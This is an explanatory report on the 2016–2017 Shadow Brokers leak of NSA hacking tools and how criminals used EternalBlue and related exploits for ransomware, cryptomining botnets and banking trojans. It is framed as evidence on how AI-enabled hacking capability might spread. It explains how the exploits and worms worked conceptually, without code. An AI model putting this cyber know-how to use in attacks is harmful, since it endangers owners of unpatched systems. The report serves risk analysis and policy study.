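# Leaked state cyber weapons in criminal hands, and what they show about the spread of AI hacking capability

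## What is a cyber weapon, and who can build one?

A cyber weapon is software that a state, or someone working for one, uses to spy on, disrupt or damage other people's computers. Lawyers and researchers have never agreed on a stricter definition. The term covers both programs that quietly copy a ministry's email and Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges and which most researchers attribute to the United States and Israel. States try to keep these weapons secret, but in April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic-intelligence service. Within three months, attackers had used the same code in WannaCry and NotPetya, two of the most damaging cyberattacks on record. Both programs spread from computer to computer by themselves. WannaCry encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom,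 while NotPetya, which started in Ukraine, made whole computers unusable. The United States and its allies attribute WannaCry to North Korea and NotPetya to Russia. Ordinary criminals kept using the leaked code for years.

### A lock on ten million doors

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. It is like a fault in a model of front-door lock that ten million households have bought, where every copy has the same fault. A burglar who knows about the fault still has to cut a pick that works on it. An *exploit* is the equivalent of that pick: code that uses one or more vulnerabilities to gain access to a system or control of it. Halstead and Righetti (2026), of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research group, point out in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* that finding a vulnerability and writing an exploit for it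 take different skills. When one exploit is not enough, attackers chain several together, as a burglar might need more picks for the locked rooms behind the front door.

A vulnerability is a *zero-day* as long as the software's maker doesn't know about it, and an *n-day* once the maker has known for some number of days. People use both words for exploits as well. Once the maker knows about the vulnerability, it can release a *patch*, a software update that removes it. The patch protects only the machines on which somebody has installed it, and many owners don't install it. The *patch window* is the time between a patch's release and its installation on most of the affected machines. This period attracts attackers because anyone who reads the maker's notice knows that unpatched machines are vulnerable.

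The *payload* is what the burglar does once inside, such as copying the papers in the desk, or padlocking every cupboard and leaving a ransom note, which is roughly what ransomware does to files. The burglar may also unlatch a cellar window to get back in later. This is a *backdoor*, a hidden way in that stays open even if the owner changes the lock on the front door.

A *worm* is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine, so the attacker doesn't have to break into each one. Some worms need people to help them spread. Many early ones, for example, travelled by email and spread only when somebody opened the attachment. Other worms spread without any human help.

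### Why states keep the faults to themselves

An intelligence agency that finds a software flaw can report it to the maker or keep it secret and use it to read foreign officials' files. Reporting it protects the software's users, including the agency's own citizens, but the agency can then no longer use the flaw against any computer that gets the fix.

States have an economic reason to keep their cyber weapons secret. RAND (2024), the American research organisation, observes that states develop such capabilities once and then use them many times, so each additional attack costs far less than developing the capability. Each further year of secrecy therefore gives a state more use from the same investment, until disclosure ends that benefit.

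States use cyber weapons mostly for espionage, and much more rarely for sabotage like Stuxnet. For at least five years, the NSA used EternalBlue, an exploit for Microsoft Windows and the most famous of the leaked tools, in surveillance and counterterrorism. The scale of such work is hard to see from outside, but RAND cites a *Washington Post* report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011.

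When the NSA keeps a software flaw secret, people outside the agency remain exposed to it. Halstead and Righetti cite an estimate that about 400 million systems were vulnerable to EternalBlue before Microsoft released its patch in March 2017. The NSA could have broken into those systems, and so could anyone else who found the same flaws or got hold of the exploit.

### Five levels of attacker

A scale from RAND helps show how much of this somebody can do without a state behind them. Most of the AI-security literature now borrows it, but RAND drew it up to work out how well an AI company would have to guard its models' weights, the learned numbers that make a trained model what it is, against thieves with varying resources. RAND calls the levels "operational capacity". They classify operations, so a powerful state can also run a cheap, low-level one. Each level includes everything below it,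 and the boundaries are thresholds on a continuum.

Halstead and Righetti use this to rank actors by the highest level each can reach. They count every state as a single actor and assume, for simplicity, that all actors on a level are equally capable. The numbers of actors come from their small survey of security experts and forecasters (17 to 21 people per round), so they are reliable to an order of magnitude at best.

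| Level | What one operation can draw on | Who reaches this level and no higher | Rough number of actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with some professional expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | 1 million |
| 2 | One broadly capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000, personal infrastructure | Individual professional hackers | 10,000–100,000 |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million, major attack infrastructure | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies | 100–1,000 |
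| 4 | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, state resources such as legal cover | Some leading cyber states, such as North Korea and Iran | 10–50 |
| 5 | 1,000 experts years ahead of the public state of the art, years of work, up to $1 billion, access built up over decades | The most capable states, such as the US, China and Russia | 5 |

Budgets rise tenfold from level 1 to 2 and from 3 to 4, and a hundredfold from level 2 to 3 and from 4 to 5. The number of actors falls as budgets rise. On these figures there are at least 2,000 individual professional hackers for every top-level state, so it matters a great deal whether a capability stays with the actors who first had it. *Low-resource actors* are individual hackers and small criminal groups, who lack a state's staff, money and legal cover. They make up levels 1 and 2 and the weaker end of level 3.

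Level 3 also includes insiders, such as a disgruntled employee with few resources but very good access. RAND groups them with criminal syndicates because the two cost about the same to defend against.

*Commodification of Cyber Capabilities* (2019) instead sorts actors into three categories (established, emerging and opportunistic), and the middle one includes both nation-states and criminal organisations. It describes a "grand cyber arms bazaar" in which sophisticated capabilities are widely available from commercial, criminal and open sources. If that is right, an actor's level is a decent guide to what it can build but a poorer guide to what it has, since a level 3 gang may have a tool that came from a level 5 actor.

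### The elite exploit

Most exploits would be of little use for causing a global outbreak. Some need a victim to click on something, some give access to only an unimportant part of the machine, and others work only on a product that few people own. Halstead and Righetti use the term *elite exploit* only for exploits with none of these weaknesses, and define it by four features.

- **It needs no action by the victim.** The pick works while the household is asleep. A worm that relies on clicks spreads only as fast as people make mistakes, and defenders can warn them which mistakes to avoid. The definition is strict: some writers count an exploit as "zero-click" if merely visiting a booby-trapped website is enough, and Halstead and Righetti do not.
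- **It runs the attacker's own code from a distance**, or "remote code execution" in the trade. For a worm, that code includes the copying mechanism as well as the payload, so every machine it takes can start on the next one.
- **It gives high privileges.** Operating systems rank programs by what they may touch, from a walled-off app through the ordinary user and the administrator up to the system itself. Code with a user's rights can already encrypt that user's files, but it may fail to reach the backups. An elite exploit gives an administrator's rights or better, which usually puts the backups within reach and makes it easier to move through the rest of the network.
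- **It works on more than 10 million systems.** The cut-off is a round number and somebody else might have picked another. The reason for having one is that the number of doors a pick fits sets a ceiling on the damage.

EternalBlue required no password and no click, and it gave the attacker system-level rights, the highest in Windows. It worked against a file-sharing feature present on Windows machines nearly everywhere.

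The definition is not meant to cover every dangerous cyber weapon. Reviewers suggested that a destructive worm might instead combine many weaker exploits of less common software, or spread widely even though it needs some help from users. Halstead and Righetti accept that either might work but leave both aside.

The NSA's analysts reportedly spent nearly a year finding the flaws behind EternalBlue and writing the code. Halstead and Righetti do not know how many analysts worked on it, so they calculate the cost for one, three and five, which gives a range of $182,000 to $910,000 in 2012 dollars. They add that this may be too low because it leaves out failed attempts. Even the highest estimate is within the $1 million that a level-3 criminal group can spend on an operation, so salaries can't be what kept such groups from building their own EternalBlue. The likelier obstacle is that very few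 people can do the work, and those who can have well-paid, legal alternatives. The work has also become harder, since an attacker today would probably need to chain three or four exploits to do what EternalBlue did alone.

It is roughly true that only the top tier can build a cyber weapon, with some known exceptions. Halstead and Righetti are close to certain only about level 5. They also reviewed a database of zero-day exploits that defenders had caught in real attacks since 2020, and traced the elite ones to the US and its allies, to companies that sell spyware to governments, and to Orange Tsai, a prize-winning researcher who hunts for flaws legitimately. They used an AI model to help with the count and call it preliminary. It also leaves out exploits that nobody has caught yet.

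### The pick, the manual and the locksmith

People who worry about cyber weapons "spreading" can mean quite different things by it, and the lock helps to keep them apart.

Anyone with a copy of a finished *tool* can use it immediately without understanding why it works, and copying software costs nothing. But a tool becomes less useful as people patch their machines, until it works only against those who neglect updates.

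Knowledge of a *technique* is more like a locksmith's manual that explains how certain kinds of lock tend to fail. It remains useful after a patch because other software may have a similar flaw, but it is nearly useless to someone who lacks the skill to build an exploit from it.

Some people also have the ability to make new tools. They can study an unfamiliar system and, some months later, produce a tool that breaks into it, and software patches don't take that ability away.

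A similar distinction applies to stolen AI secrets. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a thief can use a finished model's weights straight away. A stolen training method is not a working model, but it can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, given the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. A thief without those may do best to sell the method to somebody better equipped. Exploits are different, but the trade-off looks much the same, in that the longer something stays useful, the more resources its recipient needs to use it.

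That pattern may not hold for an AI model that finds vulnerabilities and writes exploits. Such a model is a file, so it can be copied like a tool, but it can also produce new tools.

The Atlantic Council's *A primer on the proliferation of offensive cyber capabilities* (2021) divides an offensive capability into vulnerability research and exploit development, payload development, technical command and control (the means of controlling the malware once it is in place), operational management, and training and support. A leaked exploit supplies only the first of these. The recipient has to find the rest, which will be easier for a state on level 4 than for a hobbyist.

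*Diffusion* means the spread of a capability from the few who first had it to many others. The 2017 leak is the best-documented case, at least for tools, of something that only the top tier could build reaching the tiers below. Russia is on level 5 in the table above and North Korea on level 4, so in the two famous attacks the NSA's exploits had moved down one level at most. How useful they were to people further down is a separate question, with its own evidence.

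## How did the NSA's exploits become public?

On 13 August 2016 a new Twitter account in the name of the Shadow Brokers announced an auction of hacking tools stolen from the "Equation Group". That was the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky's name for a team of hackers that almost everyone takes to be part of the NSA. The group offered a free sample for anyone to inspect and an encrypted file for the winner, according to Adam Caudill (2017), who kept a list of its releases. The sample looked genuine, and *NSA-Leaking Shadow Brokers Just Dumped Its Most Damaging Release Yet* (Goodin, 2017) reports that Kaspersky's researchers recognised the Equation Group's signatures in the leaked code. Some of the early files exploited flaws in Cisco firewalls for which no patch existed.

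### A stolen arsenal that nobody bought

The group wanted a million bitcoins from the auction. Halstead and Righetti put that at about $560 million and the bids at about $1,000, and they explain the gap by the risks bidders faced. Nobody knew exactly what was in the encrypted file or whether the group would hand over the key. Losing bidders would not get their bitcoins back, and anyone who bought stolen NSA tools so publicly could expect attention from the authorities. Nicholas Weaver, a security researcher at Berkeley, doubted that money was the point, and in Lawfare's *Shadow Brokers Redux* he calls the auction more of a publicity stunt.

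On the weekend of 7 and 8 January 2017 the Shadow Brokers tried again, this time pricing Windows tools individually. Dark Reading's *Shadow Brokers Offers Database Of Windows Exploits For Sale* lists prices from 10 to 250 bitcoins each, or about $9,000 to $228,000. That sale failed too. Within days the group announced its retirement, gave away 58 files that Kaspersky's antivirus software already detected, and left a standing offer to release everything else for 10,000 bitcoins, according to a farewell message reposted by the blog Kogonuso (2017). That was roughly $9 million at the January exchange rate, while Halstead and Righetti estimate that a single elite exploit sells for about $10 million.

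They also write that the group never tried to sell EternalBlue, EternalRomance or DoublePulsar before giving them away, but this looks wrong. Goodin reports in *Fearing Shadow Brokers leak, NSA reported critical flaw to Microsoft* that DoublePulsar was on the January list. *The Shadow Brokers Vulnerability Equities Process* (2017), a post on the national-security blog emptywheel, compares the January list with the files released in April, and the two match down to the version numbers. So the tools behind WannaCry and NotPetya were probably on sale for a few days at a small fraction of their market value. They probably went unsold more because buyers distrusted the seller than because demand for exploits was low.

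### The warning and the patch

Most of what the public knows about the NSA's warning to Microsoft comes from a May 2017 *Washington Post* report, which the Daily Herald reprinted as *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*. Former NSA employees told the *Post* that some officials had discussed whether the flaw behind EternalBlue was so dangerous that they should reveal it to Microsoft. The agency kept using the exploit for more than five years. A former senior official said that after the first leak in August 2016, the Obama administration judged that the tools had already lost some of their intelligence value and decided that the NSA would alert the affected companies.

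Nobody has published the date on which the NSA told Microsoft about EternalBlue. The agency warned the company after learning of the theft, which puts the warning between the summer of 2016 and March 2017. Goodin lists some circumstantial clues. Five weeks after the January price list appeared, Microsoft cancelled its monthly security update for the first time, citing an undisclosed last-minute problem. On 14 March it released the patch for EternalBlue without its usual credit to whoever reported the flaw. This sequence fits a warning in January well but doesn't rule out one in the autumn. Microsoft would neither confirm nor deny that the NSA was its source.

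The public also got a hint three months before the leak. Security Intelligence notes that the January offer prompted US-CERT, the American government's computer-emergency team, to advise people to deal with possible weaknesses in Windows file sharing. Few people outside the security industry probably noticed. Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official, complained to the *Post* that no senior official had said publicly how serious the March patch was.

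### What came out on 14 April

On 8 April 2017 the Shadow Brokers gave away the key to the file they had failed to auction (Malwarebytes, *ShadowBrokers fails to collect 1M bitcoins*, 2017). Weaver found the contents underwhelming. Six days later, on Good Friday, the group published nearly 300 megabytes of far more dangerous material.

| Item | What it did |
|---|---|
| EternalBlue, EternalRomance, EternalChampion, EternalSynergy | Broke into Windows machines through file sharing |
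| EsteemAudit | Broke into Windows XP and Windows Server 2003 through the remote-desktop feature |
| ExplodingCan | Broke into web servers running on Windows Server 2003 |
| EskimoRoll | Attacked the servers that check logins on company networks |
| DoublePulsar | Backdoor that EternalBlue installed, through which an attacker could load other software |
| FuzzBunch | Control panel for choosing, setting up and launching the exploits |
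| DanderSpritz | Program for watching and controlling a machine after the break-in |

The release also contained the NSA's notes on breaking into a company that connects Middle Eastern banks to SWIFT, the international payment-messaging network. The notes embarrassed the agency but were of little use for carrying out attacks.

FuzzBunch was probably the most important leaked item for anyone who could not have written the others. It resembles Metasploit, a toolkit that security testers have long used. According to Qualys (2017), a security company, the user picks an exploit and the program automatically collects the details of the target and the settings for the attack. Without FuzzBunch, someone who has only the exploit may have to work out which machines it suits and how to keep it from failing, which takes some of the skill that went into building it.

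The NSA seems to have needed easy-to-use tools for its own staff. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core*, a reprint of a *New York Times* report of November 2017, describes how experienced operators in Tailored Access Operations (TAO), the agency's hacking unit, devised ways into foreign networks and junior operators then took over to extract the information. Tools simple enough for junior operators could also be used by outsiders.

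Using the leaked files seems to have required some technical knowledge. The Intercept, in an article reprinted as TRANSCEND Media Service's *Leaked NSA Malware Threatens Windows Users Around the World*, limited the danger to people with enough of it. Others described a wider risk. Matthew Hickey, a security expert who examined the files on the day of the release, said that it put cyber weapons in the hands of "anyone who downloads it", and the *Post* thought that "even a novice hacker" could cause damage. The release included exploits, payloads and the means of controlling hacked machines, which are three of the Atlantic Council's five parts of an offensive capability. It didn't include the other two, training and people to run an operation.

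The NSA built EternalBlue to break into machines that its operators had chosen. It didn't contain a worm, so anyone who wanted to cause an outbreak had to add code to spread it from one machine to the next.

### How EternalBlue got in

Windows computers share files through a protocol, a set of rules for exchanging messages, whose first version dates from 1983. Microsoft had formally discouraged the use of that version since 2014, but many computers still accepted it. A computer with file sharing switched on waits for requests from other computers. EternalBlue sends it a request that the old code mishandles, which makes the computer run the sender's instructions.

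EternalBlue needed no click or password because the file-sharing service it exploited processes messages from other machines automatically, before the sender logs in. The attacker's code ran with the highest privileges because the service already had them.

On many machines the service was reachable from the open internet. Goodin notes that most firewalls should have blocked it, so a well-run organisation was probably safe from a direct attack from outside. An attacker already inside the network could still reach it, because office computers share files all day. One former NSA employee told the *Post* that if a target had discovered the exploit and turned it on the United States, a single foothold inside the Defense Department's network could have compromised everything.

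The same former employee compared using EternalBlue to "fishing with dynamite". In its early years, it tended to crash the machines it attacked, so it was nicknamed EternalBlueScreen, after the screen that Windows shows when it fails. At that time, NSA hackers needed a senior supervisor's approval for each target. The agency later made it more stable, but it isn't clear how much of that work was in the leaked copy, since none of the leaked files date from after 2013. At the time of the leak, there was no sign that the exploits worked on Windows 10, but The Intercept cited an estimate that the vulnerable versions of Windows ran on more than 65 per cent of desktop computers browsing the web.

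### An n-day by the time it leaked

On the day of the release, experts thought the leak contained several zero-days. Hickey and another researcher, Kevin Beaumont, counted EternalBlue among them. According to a widely read security account on Twitter, cited in Fortune (2017), the exploits worked when researchers tried them because Microsoft had not included the March patches in its latest test software. Microsoft then said it had already dealt with all but three of the leaked exploits.

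| Date | Event | Days after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft's patch | 0 |
| 14 April 2017 | Release of EternalBlue | 31 |
| 12 May 2017 | WannaCry | 59 |
| 27 June 2017 | NotPetya | 105 |

EternalBlue was therefore an n-day when it reached the public, and had been for at least 31 days. Every machine that either worm entered through it was unpatched. Owners of Windows versions that Microsoft still supported had had about two months to install the March patch before WannaCry, and three and a half before NotPetya. The March patch did not cover older versions, and most people still running Windows XP could not get a patch until 13 May, the day after WannaCry began.

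The Shadow Brokers later claimed credit for the delay. In a May 2017 post quoted in emptywheel's *Shadow Brokers* (2017), they said they had published 90 days after showing the tools and 30 days after Microsoft's patch. The dates roughly match, but only the group knows whether it was waiting for the patch. The delay mattered either way, because if the group had published in January, when it was already advertising the tools, no patch would have existed for anyone with a vulnerable version of Windows.

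### The subscription service

The group returned a few days after WannaCry and offered subscribers a batch of stolen material each month for a fee, comparing the service to a "wine-of-month club". It claimed to hold 75 per cent of the American cyber arsenal and advertised exploits for phones, web browsers, routers and Windows 10, along with data from central banks and from foreign nuclear and missile programmes.

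The Shadow Brokers first charged subscribers 100 units of the cryptocurrency Zcash a month, worth about $24,000, according to SiliconANGLE's *100 Zcash* (2017). On 28 June, the day after NotPetya, the group said it had sent out the first batch and had "many many subscribers", according to SecurityWeek. It also doubled the price. An anonymous analyst tried to trace payments in Monero, another cryptocurrency, and concluded in *TheShadowBrokers may have received up to 1500 Monero* that the group had received at most about $66,000 in Monero for June, which would be three subscriptions at that month's price. It may have received more in Zcash, where payments are hard to see. By September the group was offering two batches a month and selling old ones, and in October it cut its prices. These changes suggest that the business was not thriving.

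### Who took the tools, and how

The *New York Times* reported that fifteen months after the first post, investigators still didn't know whether an outsider had hacked the NSA, an insider had leaked the tools, or both.

The leaked files contain clues to several possible origins. The group had complete TAO tool kits, which suggests that somebody carried them out on a thumb drive. It also had unrelated slide decks and an old manual, which seem to have been taken on other occasions. Weaver thinks there was more than one source. In Lawfare's *The Shadow Brokers' "Dump of the Month" Club*, he argues that the bank material most likely came from an analyst's internet-connected workstation in Texas, while some of the other exploits seem to come from folders in active use. The Windows exploits, which did the damage, are the only release without many clues to their origin.

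If an insider leaked the tools, the obvious suspect was Harold Martin, an NSA contractor whom the FBI arrested in 2016. Over many years he had filled his house, shed and car with classified material. Former officials said the tools he had taken were identical to those the Shadow Brokers released. But investigators didn't believe he had deliberately given them to the group, which went on posting messages with its usual cryptographic signature while he was in custody. He pleaded guilty in 2019 to retaining national defence information and was sentenced to nine years in prison. Another possible source is a TAO developer who took tools home, where Russian hackers stole them from his computer.

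Edward Snowden, the contractor who had leaked NSA documents in 2013, suspected an outside hack. According to The Week's *How the NSA got hacked*, he thought a state had probably hijacked one of the servers through which the NSA ran its operations. That can't explain the slide decks, which nobody had reason to leave on such a server, but it might explain some of the code. Using an exploit can also expose it to others. CyberScoop reports that a Chinese-linked group known as Buckeye was already using NSA-linked tools in March 2016, and may have copied them from an attack it observed.

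American officials strongly believed that Russia was behind the Shadow Brokers. They pointed to the slow release of material over many months, which resembled the release of Democratic Party emails in 2016. They also saw a motive for Russia to retaliate, because American companies had exposed Russian hacking groups in a series of reports. The group taunted a former member of TAO with details of secret operations that most of the unit's hackers didn't know. That shows excellent access, but an insider might have had it too. The posts combined comically broken English with casual references to American politics, which suggests that the writer was putting on an act, but they are weak evidence of anything else.

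The failed sales don't show whether a criminal or a state was behind the leak. A criminal after money would hardly have given away his best exploits, though the March patch had already made them worth much less. A state that wanted to humiliate the NSA would have had little reason to keep changing its prices, except as cover. In 2019 David Aitel, a former NSA computer scientist, said he didn't know if anybody knew who was responsible other than the Russians, and that it might not even be the Russians.

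## What did ordinary criminals do with the leaked exploits?

Criminals were studying the tools within days. The leak had come without any training, but on 17 April 2017, three days after the release, a respected member of a leading Russian-language criminal forum posted a free, detailed guide to setting up EternalBlue and the DoublePulsar backdoor, according to Recorded Future's *Chinese and Russian Cyber Communities Dig Into Malware From April Shadow Brokers*. In another thread, a member who had scanned a victim's network and found a machine running the old Windows file-sharing protocol asked for an exploit that would work on it, and several others recommended EternalBlue.

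Levi Gundert, a vice-president at Recorded Future, which monitors criminal forums, said in an article by Sheridan (2017) that criminals saw a chance to use the exploits before most of the world had patched. Trend Micro's *Malware Using Exploits from Shadow Brokers Leak Reportedly in the Wild* cites scans from late April that found the DoublePulsar backdoor already on more than 40,000 machines. Check Point, an Israeli security company, puts the number before WannaCry at more than 400,000, in about 150 countries. The tenfold gap is probably due partly to growth and partly to a difference in method. It isn't known whether one attacker or many planted the backdoors, so they can't all be attributed to criminals.

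### Ransomware

One early claim to have used EternalBlue was probably false. Before the end of April, the developer of AES-NI, a ransomware program in circulation since at least February, said he had used the exploit to break into servers, and he named his new version the "NSA EXPLOIT EDITION". Trend Micro reports that his only proof was a screenshot of him scanning a server with the leaked tools. Security researchers thought he was more likely copying the operators of Crysis, another ransomware family, who looked for computers with remote desktop open to the internet and guessed their passwords.

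If he was telling the truth, he replaced password guessing with EternalBlue. That would have been an improvement, because guessing fails against a strong password, while EternalBlue works without one. He demanded 1.5 bitcoins from each victim, then worth about $1,900. There is no public figure for how many paid.

Other ransomware developers followed WannaCry. Cisco's security-research arm, Talos, lists Uiwix among the first copycats. A year later, the Slovak antivirus company ESET (2018) suggested that a campaign using ransomware called Satan might explain a new peak in EternalBlue attacks. It is not known how much money Uiwix or Satan made.

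### Mining on other people's computers

Cryptocurrency mining suited the exploit better. Miners run the heavy calculations that keep a currency such as Monero working and receive new coins in return. Criminals can avoid paying for machines and electricity by hijacking other people's computers. Each computer earns very little, so they need a great many and have to keep the owners from noticing.

The best-documented early case is Adylkuzz, malware that uses infected computers to mine the cryptocurrency Monero. During the WannaCry outbreak, researchers connected a vulnerable computer to the internet and waited for the worm to infect it. Adylkuzz infected it instead within 20 minutes, and the same thing happened each time they repeated the test. Proofpoint's *Adylkuzz Cryptocurrency Mining Malware Spreading for Weeks Via EternalBlue/DoublePulsar* dates the campaign to 2 May at the latest and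 possibly to 24 April, when payments to one of its Monero addresses began to rise. The earlier date is ten days after the leak and 18 days before WannaCry.

Proofpoint lists a version of Adylkuzz from 2014. In 2017 its operators gained an easy way to install it on strangers' machines without tricking anybody into opening a file. Adylkuzz was not a worm. SonicWall's *Attackers use EternalBlue exploit to enroll Adylkuzz mining botnet* notes that the program could not break into other machines by itself, so the attackers scanned for targets and broke in with separate tools. Proofpoint counted more than 20 servers doing this.

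Once installed, Adylkuzz blocked the file-sharing connection it had arrived through, which shut out rival criminals and WannaCry. Proofpoint thought this might have slowed WannaCry's spread. By mid-May, three of the operators' Monero addresses had received over $43,000 in total, and the researchers expected to find many more addresses.

A larger operation called Smominru began by the end of May 2017. It was a botnet, a set of hijacked machines controlled as a group. Proofpoint's *Smominru Monero mining botnet making millions for operators* reports that by early 2018 it controlled more than 526,000 Windows machines, most of them probably servers. Its operators had mined about 8,900 Monero, worth between $2.8 million and $3.6 million at that week's prices, and were adding about $8,500 a day. Each machine had earned them around $6 in total and was bringing in less than two cents a day, so their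 income depended on controlling a very large number of machines.

The group didn't rely only on EternalBlue. Other researchers saw it attack database servers, and Proofpoint believed it was probably also using EsteemAudit, the leaked exploit for remote desktops. The group was also hard to shut down. When Proofpoint persuaded a mining service to ban the group's payment address, the group registered new domains, switched to another address and recovered two-thirds of its computing power.

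WannaMine, another Monero miner, appeared in late 2017. It first tried to spread through a network with passwords stolen from the infected machine, and used EternalBlue where those failed.

### Banking trojans

A banking trojan poses as something harmless and then steals money from people who bank online. Its operators usually deliver it by email, and they continued to do so after the leak. Previously, when a victim opened the attachment, the operators got into that one computer and needed stolen passwords or more emails to reach the rest of the office. With EternalBlue, they could spread from that computer to every unpatched machine on the same network.

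By 5 September 2017, the operators of Retefe, a trojan aimed at bank customers in Switzerland and a few other countries, were using EternalBlue to spread it from one computer to another. They left the exploit out of the copies it installed, so those copies could not use it to spread further. TrickBot, a much bigger trojan, gained a component for spreading inside networks in mid-2017, and its developers later added leaked exploits. There is no good estimate of how much either gang earned from the exploits beyond its ordinary thefts.

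### How long it lasted

Kaspersky's *IT threat evolution Q2 2017. Statistics* reports that the company's software had blocked more than five million attempted attacks using the leaked network exploits by the end of June 2017, 82 per cent of them in the final 30 days. This total includes attacks by both state worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, so it doesn't measure criminal use alone. NotPetya caused a sharp peak at the end of June. The total also counts attempts rather than attackers, and one infected machine can attack thousands of others. WannaCry broke out before those 30 days began, though, so its first wave does not account for all of the growth in June.

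Kaspersky reported that in the same quarter, the number of its users who faced attacks through Microsoft Office almost tripled, to 1.5 million, mainly because of a flaw unrelated to the Shadow Brokers. Microsoft had patched that flaw too, on 11 April. Kaspersky attributes the flaw's popularity partly to free programs that built the booby-trapped documents. Criminals seem to have cared more about whether an exploit was easy to use than about who had written it.

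In the months after WannaCry, ESET detected only hundreds of attempted EternalBlue attacks a day. Attempts began to climb again in September 2017 and by April 2018 had passed all earlier levels. They peaked in the second quarter of 2019, two years after the leak, and had fallen to half that level by the end of March 2020 (ESET, 2019; ESET, 2020).

Some of those attempts were harmless. According to Verdict, a British technology news site, ESET cautioned that companies' own security teams use EternalBlue to look for weak machines on their networks. These tests must have inflated the numbers, but they are unlikely to account for most of several hundred thousand attempts a day.

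Counts of vulnerable machines are harder to compare, because each researcher counted something different. In mid-2017 a security researcher named Erez released a free scanner called Eternal Blues, and people used it to check more than eight million addresses. Security Affairs' *Eternal Blues scanner allowed to find 50,000 EternalBlue-vulnerable host* reports that it found about 50,000 vulnerable machines, or one in nine of the machines on a network, and that faults in the tool made it miss many others. One network of almost 10,000 machines had only two vulnerable ones, which would still have given an intruder a way in.

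The later figures come from Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet.

| Date | Attempts detected by ESET | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2017 | Hundreds a day | About 50,000 vulnerable, an undercount |
| April 2018 | Above all earlier levels | No count |
| Spring 2019 | Highest on record | Almost 1 million with the old file-sharing protocol open to the internet, patched or not |
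| Early 2020 | Half the 2019 peak, still hundreds of thousands a day | About 1 million, counted the same way |
| July 2022 | No count | 5,565 vulnerable and open to the internet |

The last figure is from Kopriva (2022), in *EternalBlue 5 years after WannaCry and NotPetya*. Many of the million machines already had the patch, so the two figures don't show that the number of vulnerable machines fell from a million to about 5,500. Verdict's 2019 ranking of companies by unpatched machines on their networks gives a rough minimum for that year. Amazon is seventh with 21,090, so the top seven had at least 147,000 between them if the label "unpatched" is accurate. On that basis, the number had fallen steeply by 2022, but the decline took five years. Kopriva's search also covers only machines that anyone on the internet can reach, which leaves out those inside company networks, where the banking trojans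 spread.

### The dispute over Baltimore

In May 2019, ransomware froze thousands of Baltimore city government computers, shutting down email and disrupting house sales, water bills and health alerts. On 25 May, Nicole Perlroth and Scott Shane, citing security experts briefed on the case, reported in the *New York Times* that the attackers had used EternalBlue. Baltimore's leaders quickly blamed the NSA.

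Within days, Dutch Ruppersberger, a Maryland congressman, said the agency had told him it had no evidence that EternalBlue played any part. Joe Stewart, an independent malware analyst, examined a sample of the ransomware, RobbinHood, and found no trace of the exploit in it.

Neither denial is conclusive. The NSA had an obvious interest in the answer. Stewart's finding is better evidence, but the intruders could have used EternalBlue separately to move around the network before they installed the ransomware. Perlroth's own later account comes closest to settling the matter. In her 2021 book on the trade in cyber weapons, she accepted that the ransomware had not spread with EternalBlue, but criticised people for making so much of what she called a "technical detail".

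She was right that other criminals were using EternalBlue heavily that spring. But the detail matters if Baltimore is meant to show what the leak did. Most likely it shows that a ransomware gang could cripple a large city without the NSA's exploits. Rob Graham, a security consultant, argued at the time that an organisation with many Windows machines still unpatched after two years had only itself to blame. His argument is about fault, and it would apply equally if the *Times* had been right.

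### Why no gang built another WannaCry

Halstead and Righetti know of no case in which a criminal gang released a worm designed to infect and damage as many machines as possible. This needs explaining, because EternalBlue was free to download.

The gangs may have run out of time. Halstead and Righetti think it was difficult for anyone without a state's resources to build a worm around the exploit before most systems were patched, which takes several months. Smominru counts against this view. Ten months after the patch, its operators controlled more than twice as many machines as the 230,000 or so that WannaCry had infected. Even allowing for the machines they reached by other means, plenty of vulnerable computers were left. According to ESET, WannaCry was still turning up in early 2020, mostly in countries such as Turkey, Thailand and Indonesia that probably had many unpatched machines. Patching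 probably protected the victims worth extorting more than others, because organisations with money and valuable data are also likelier to install updates.

Another possibility is that the work left after the exploit was still too hard. A ready-made ransomware payload costs about $1,000, and the other software in the two state worms was free, so nearly all of the remaining cost was skilled labour. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry took between 3 and 25 person-months, though they acknowledge that their inputs are subjective. One professional hacker could do the work at the low end of that range, but the high end would need a team. North Korea's programmers made numerous errors even with state backing.

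EternalRocks is the main evidence against the view that criminals lacked the skill to build a worm from the leaked exploits. This worm appeared about a month after the leak and used seven of the NSA's tools, where WannaCry had used two. After breaking in, it waited 24 hours before downloading the rest of its exploits, a delay that Cisco Talos describes as effective against the test environments in which analysts run suspicious files. Nobody has established who wrote EternalRocks or how many people worked on it, so it may not have been an amateur's work. It also had no destructive payload. Still, somebody had done most of the work of building a destructive worm in about a month, and by the end of 2017 the developers of WannaMine and TrickBot had also written code that spread from machine to machine. A shortage of skill can explain why no gang produced a worm in May or June 2017, but not why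 none did in 2018.

A worm may be a bad way to make money. WannaCry's bitcoin addresses received about $250,000, or roughly a dollar per infected machine. WannaCry is not a perfect test, though, because faults in its code and payment system reduced its income. If one victim in ten had paid the $300 it first demanded, the total would have been about $7 million.

For comparison, the operators of SamSam chose their victims individually and installed their ransomware by hand. According to a 2018 US indictment, they collected more than $6 million from just over 200 victims in a little under three years. So a well-made worm might have earned as much as a successful targeted gang, and faster. But its owners would have had to deal with some 23,000 paying victims, and Halstead and Righetti point out that ransoms often involve long negotiations. A gang that picks its victims can also set each ransom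 by what the victim can afford. North Korea seems to have drawn the same lesson. Halstead and Righetti attribute to it the theft of up to $1.5 billion from a single cryptocurrency exchange, and it has not released another worm on WannaCry's scale.

The extra trouble might have been worth it if a big worm didn't also attract police worldwide. Conficker, which a Ukrainian criminal group released in 2008, infected about ten million machines, far more than its makers had intended. Many security researchers began watching it, so the group decided it was "too hot to use", and the botnet never carried out a major attack.

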